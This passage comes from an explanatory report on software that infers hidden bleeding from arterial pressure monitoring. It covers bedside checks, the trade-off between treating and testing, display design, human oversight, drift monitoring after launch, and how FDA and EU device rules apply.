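| 1–3 minutes | The pressure trace, the height of the sensor and a cuff reading | A sensor fault |
| 3–5 minutes | Drugs that anyone started, stopped or changed recently | Relaxed vessels, or a heart rate that cannot rise |
| 5–10 minutes | An ultrasound scan of the heart and chest | A poorly filled heart, a weak heart or pooled blood |

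The sensor for an arterial catheter sits outside the body and should be level with the heart. If it is 10 cm too high, it reads about 7.4 mmHg too low. In the first worked example, the program treated each 1 mmHg fall in pressure as 50 ml of lost blood. If someone lowered the bed by 10 cm without moving the sensor, that program would report a false loss of about 370 ml. Readings from an arm cuff would not have this error.

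The drug check matters because the program may have no record of what staff just gave. A new sedative or an empty noradrenaline syringe can relax the vessels. A beta-blocker or a pacemaker can hold the heart rate steady during a bleed. A clot may also block a drain and make the bleeding appear to stop.

The last test should be the one whose result differs most between the leading explanations. Suppose the program gives bleeding a probability of 55%, relaxed vessels 35% and a weak heart 10%, and a scan shows a small heart that contracts strongly. If that finding occurs in 80% of patients who are bleeding, 20% of those with relaxed vessels and 5% of those with a weak heart, the probability of bleeding rises to 85%. A fast pulse at the wrist would hardly change that probability.

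While they check, staff can use reversible treatments, such as raising the patient's legs or adjusting a noradrenaline infusion, which can be changed within minutes. A transfusion or an operation can't be undone, so the protocol would first require a sign of bleeding from outside the model, such as fresh blood in the drains, pooled blood on the scan, or a larger fall in haemoglobin than the fluid given would explain. An ordinary scan can miss a clot behind the heart, so a clear scan lowers the suspicion but shouldn't end the search.

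Some hospital protocols require treatment as soon as a computer system raises an alert. The South Florida Times describes a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, whose computer system flagged a new emergency patient for sepsis. The protocol required Adam Hart, who was working in the emergency room, to give a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. That dose could be dangerous for a patient whose heart or kidneys are failing.

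### When waiting is the greater danger

Ten minutes of checking costs 50 ml of blood if the patient is losing 5 ml a minute, and a litre if the patient is losing 100 ml a minute. Staff should treat first when:

probability of bleeding × harm of waiting > probability of another cause × harm of the wrong treatment

Suppose the probability that a patient is bleeding is 55%, and treating a patient who isn't bleeding does 4 units of harm. The expected harm of treating at once is then 1.8 units (45% of 4). If waiting for a test would do 10 units of harm to a bleeding patient, the expected harm of waiting is 5.5 units, so the team should treat at once. If waiting would do only 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.55 units, so the team should test first. This assumes the test would settle whether the patient is bleeding. A less decisive test makes waiting less worthwhile.

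A hospital can turn this sum into rules beforehand, since nobody will do it at the bedside. If the patient's heart stops, the drains fill rapidly or the pressure is too low to supply the brain, the team calls the surgeon, starts treatment and scans while treating. These triggers should be things staff can observe. If the program's estimate of the bleeding rate could trigger treatment, a badly wrong estimate would also make staff skip the check meant to catch it.

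### What experiments say about display choices

A well-designed screen might make these checks easier, but there is little direct evidence for this. The most relevant experiments concern diagnoses and treatment advice, not hidden states that software infers from monitoring data.

Designers can choose whether a display shows uncertainty. The closest test of this choice is the experiment in which a model withheld its wrong predictions, and some clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a "no". When a bleeding monitor cannot give an estimate, displaying "bleeding not ruled out" might therefore work better than showing nothing, though the experiment did not test such wording.

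Designers could also list alternative explanations. In the sepsis experiment with 228 physicians, neither a single recommendation nor a list of options made a significant difference compared with no advice. In the study of deliberately biased AI, clinicians saw ratings for all three diagnoses, and the biased ratings still misled them. A list helps only if its probabilities are roughly right or it prompts someone to do a further test.

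A third option is to ask for the clinician's judgement before showing the program's. The doctors in the simulated intensive care unit and the experts who estimated the share of tumour cells answered before they saw the AI's advice. But neither study included a group that saw the AI's advice first, so neither can show whether answering first helps. Answering first does leave a record of the clinician's independent judgement, which is useful in a later audit. Because it takes time, a hospital might require it only before treatments that are hard to reverse.

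The case for labelling values as measured or estimated comes from reasoning about how people read a monitor, not from trials. In the first worked example, the screen could show:

Arterial pressure: 68 mmHg (measured)

Blood loss: 50 ml a minute (estimated; could be zero if the vessels have relaxed)

Labelling each value as either measured or estimated is a little crude, because a pulse oximeter's reading is also an estimate. Staff would learn more from seeing the time and result of the last comparison with a reference measurement. For example, "Cardiac output 4.1, last checked by thermodilution at 09:40" lets a doctor see how old the evidence is. For an estimate of bleeding, the display might have to show that it has never been checked in that patient.

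Explaining how the program reached its answer may not help either. Evans (2026) calls the research inconclusive on whether explanations make such software more useful to clinicians or affect their trust in it.

### When the human in the loop has nothing to check with

Hospitals and manufacturers often cite as their main safeguard a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Critics object that this oversight can exist in name only. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, calls it insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output or face too many recommendations.

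The objection is stronger when the driver is hidden, because a nurse who can see only the pressure and heart rate must repeat the program's inference from the same evidence and will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that among 100 bleeding patients, a doctor working alone would miss 20 and the program would miss 10. Both will miss about two of the same patients if their errors are independent, but ten if every patient the program misses is on a beta-blocker that also misleads the doctor. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which concerns doctors working with language models, recommends tracking the rate of these shared failures, or "double-fault" rate.

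Staff may also lack the authority to act on a disagreement. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes a survey in which 29% of nurses said they could not override an AI system's determinations when they disagreed. Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of nurses whose facilities used software to predict patients' outcomes and risks could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. These shares may not hold for nurses in general, because National Nurses United is a union that campaigns for rules on AI and nurses with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

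*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an AI Now Institute report that drew on focus groups with nurses, found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for an error. The report opens with the night shift of Susan, a fictional nurse based on several real nurses' experiences. While she is checking one patient, a remote nurse whose name she never learns sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Later she looks for mistakes in AI-written summaries and orders. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Her shift illustrates how checking a program's output can take time away from examining patients, although a composite can't show how common such experiences are.

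Other nurses report the opposite effect. In an account from the University of California, a nurse recalls when every emergency patient went through a laborious sepsis protocol. An AI model now helps staff rule out low-risk patients, so they can spend more time with the rest.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it doesn't depend on one nurse catching each error, because a hospital can also audit past cases, change the alert threshold, restrict the program to patients for whom it works, or switch it off. Reviewers can use evidence that did not exist at the time of the alert, such as what the surgeon found. But this kind of oversight takes weeks, which is too late to help the patient whose alert was wrong, and it requires somebody to keep checking after the program goes into use.

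### Monitoring the program after launch

Drift is a change in a program's accuracy over time, and it can happen even if the software stays the same. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in laboratory equipment, patients and medical practice among the causes, and states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they deploy.

Drift can be hard to detect from the number of alerts. On the ward of 1,000 patients described earlier, the program raised 116 alerts and missed two of the 20 patients who were bleeding. Suppose doctors begin giving more patients beta-blockers, and the program now detects 12 bleeding patients instead of 18. If the number of false alerts stays the same, the program will raise 110 alerts, only 5% fewer than before, but miss eight bleeding patients, four times as many.

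Logging overrides, the alerts that staff reject, would add little information. If staff correctly rejected every false alert, the override rate would rise from 84% to 89%. In practice, it could also rise because staff were tired of alerts, or fall because they had stopped questioning them. Checking a random 100 of the patients without an alert would find only about one of the eight missed cases. A more efficient method would be to list every patient with confirmed bleeding and check whether the program had raised an alert before staff found the bleeding, although this would still miss any bleeding that nobody discovered.

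Feedback from clinicians has a similar gap. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that lets doctors rate each AI result and prompts them to explain negative ratings. Over 13 weeks, one institution collected 638 ratings, 78.1% of them positive. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on what doctors thought of the rest. The reasons for the roughly 140 negative ratings are probably more useful than the approval percentage.

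Incident reports can capture harm that ratings miss, but only if someone suspects the software. If a program falsely reassures staff and they find a bleed two hours late, the delay may look like an ordinary complication of surgery. To investigate, the hospital would need the raw signals, the software version, the estimate on the screen at the time and a record of what staff did. Without these records, an update to the program could make the error impossible to reproduce.

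Several proposals describe how to respond to a bad result. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends first running a program silently, then setting triggers in advance for recalibrating, suspending or retiring it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* would give named people the power to pause a tool and require them to order a new audit after any major version change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says hospitals should be able to restore an earlier version and should check patient groups separately, because overall accuracy can hide a decline in one group.

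There is much less guidance on the details. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources and found one guideline, which gave little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* calls for research on which results should trigger action, and on how to audit a program when the true answers arrive late or for only a few patients. For a program that infers bleeding, the true answers arrive both late and for only a few patients.

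Responsibility is also unsettled. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed separate duties for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework that also covers incident investigation and redress for patients, but notes that existing law does not impose every duty in it.

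### The review that found no ongoing oversight in 12 studies

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI that found none reporting a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the software after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The article does not name the review or its authors, and the original has been hard to trace, so it is unclear how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

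The headline also overstates the finding. A study may not mention oversight that a hospital has, particularly if its focus is the model's accuracy. Even if the 12 were a random sample with complete reporting, up to about 22% of all such projects could have a formal mechanism.

PACS-AI is one working example, and *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another, which combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring of an AI agent inside a hospital's record system. The agent's developers agree that such implementations are rare. So the figure fits other evidence that oversight after launch is uncommon, but it only weakly supports the claim that oversight ends.

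### Why US rules treat a bleeding monitor as a medical device

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA issued its current interpretation of that exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, though the law it interprets is. Software must meet all four of the law's criteria to be exempt. The right-hand column applies them to a program that reads a continuous arterial pressure trace and reports "ongoing blood loss".

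| To be exempt, the software must | The bleeding program |
|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a device that measures the body | Fails, because it analyses a continuous signal |
| Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline | Fails, because the FDA does not count a continuous signal as medical information |
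| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

A "pattern" means repeated measurements, which need not be very frequent. The FDA's examples of devices include software that looks for deterioration in hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen saturation, and software that checks a glucose sensor every 30 minutes. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't form a pattern, though the agency acknowledges a continuum between such visits and repeated monitoring.

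A developer could not easily avoid regulation by changing the inputs. Software that raises an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from the patient's record is also a device, because it gives a specific output to support an urgent decision. Replacing the output "ongoing blood loss" with a ranked list of causes might satisfy the third criterion, but the program would still fail the other three.

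The FDA's reasoning about urgency applies at the bedside. Its guidance states that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, because they don't have time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not accept that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision can independently review the basis for a recommendation, however well the screen explains it.

The January revision did relax other parts of the policy. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the law. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision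 Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from an FDA webinar, explain that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth. They say the agency will continue to oversee products that include software that uses near real-time physiological measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

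Regulating a program as a medical device does not guarantee that it helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. The search may have missed some trials, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

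### Reviewing the basis for an inferred state

The fourth criterion is also a useful design standard for non-exempt software. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the algorithm and its validation in plain language, and show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. It also wants recommendations to be based on information that clinicians can understand independently.

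The guidance does not specifically discuss latent variables, which make the last recommendation difficult to follow. A doctor knows what a blood pressure of 68 mmHg means, but iCVS also relies on S, its estimate of autonomic nerve activity, and a doctor cannot confirm an S of 0.6 by examining the patient. Displaying S would disclose a step in the calculation without giving the doctor a way to check it.

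A list of inputs would not be enough either, because the basis for a recommendation about a hidden driver also includes the assumptions that turn the signals into an answer. In the first worked example, the doctor could confirm the fall in pressure and the arithmetic, but the estimate would still be wrong if the vessels had relaxed. To review the basis, a doctor would need to see the causes the program considered, any important ones it left out, how the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions, and which test could prove the estimate wrong. Much of this could go in the instructions and staff training, leaving room on the screen for the assumption that matters most for the patient.

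### When the EU's AI rules will apply to medical devices

The European Union regulates such software under its medical device law. Its AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

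The August 2028 date applies to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, when the device law requires an outside body to assess it. A bleeding monitor would almost certainly qualify, because the device law requires this for software that monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
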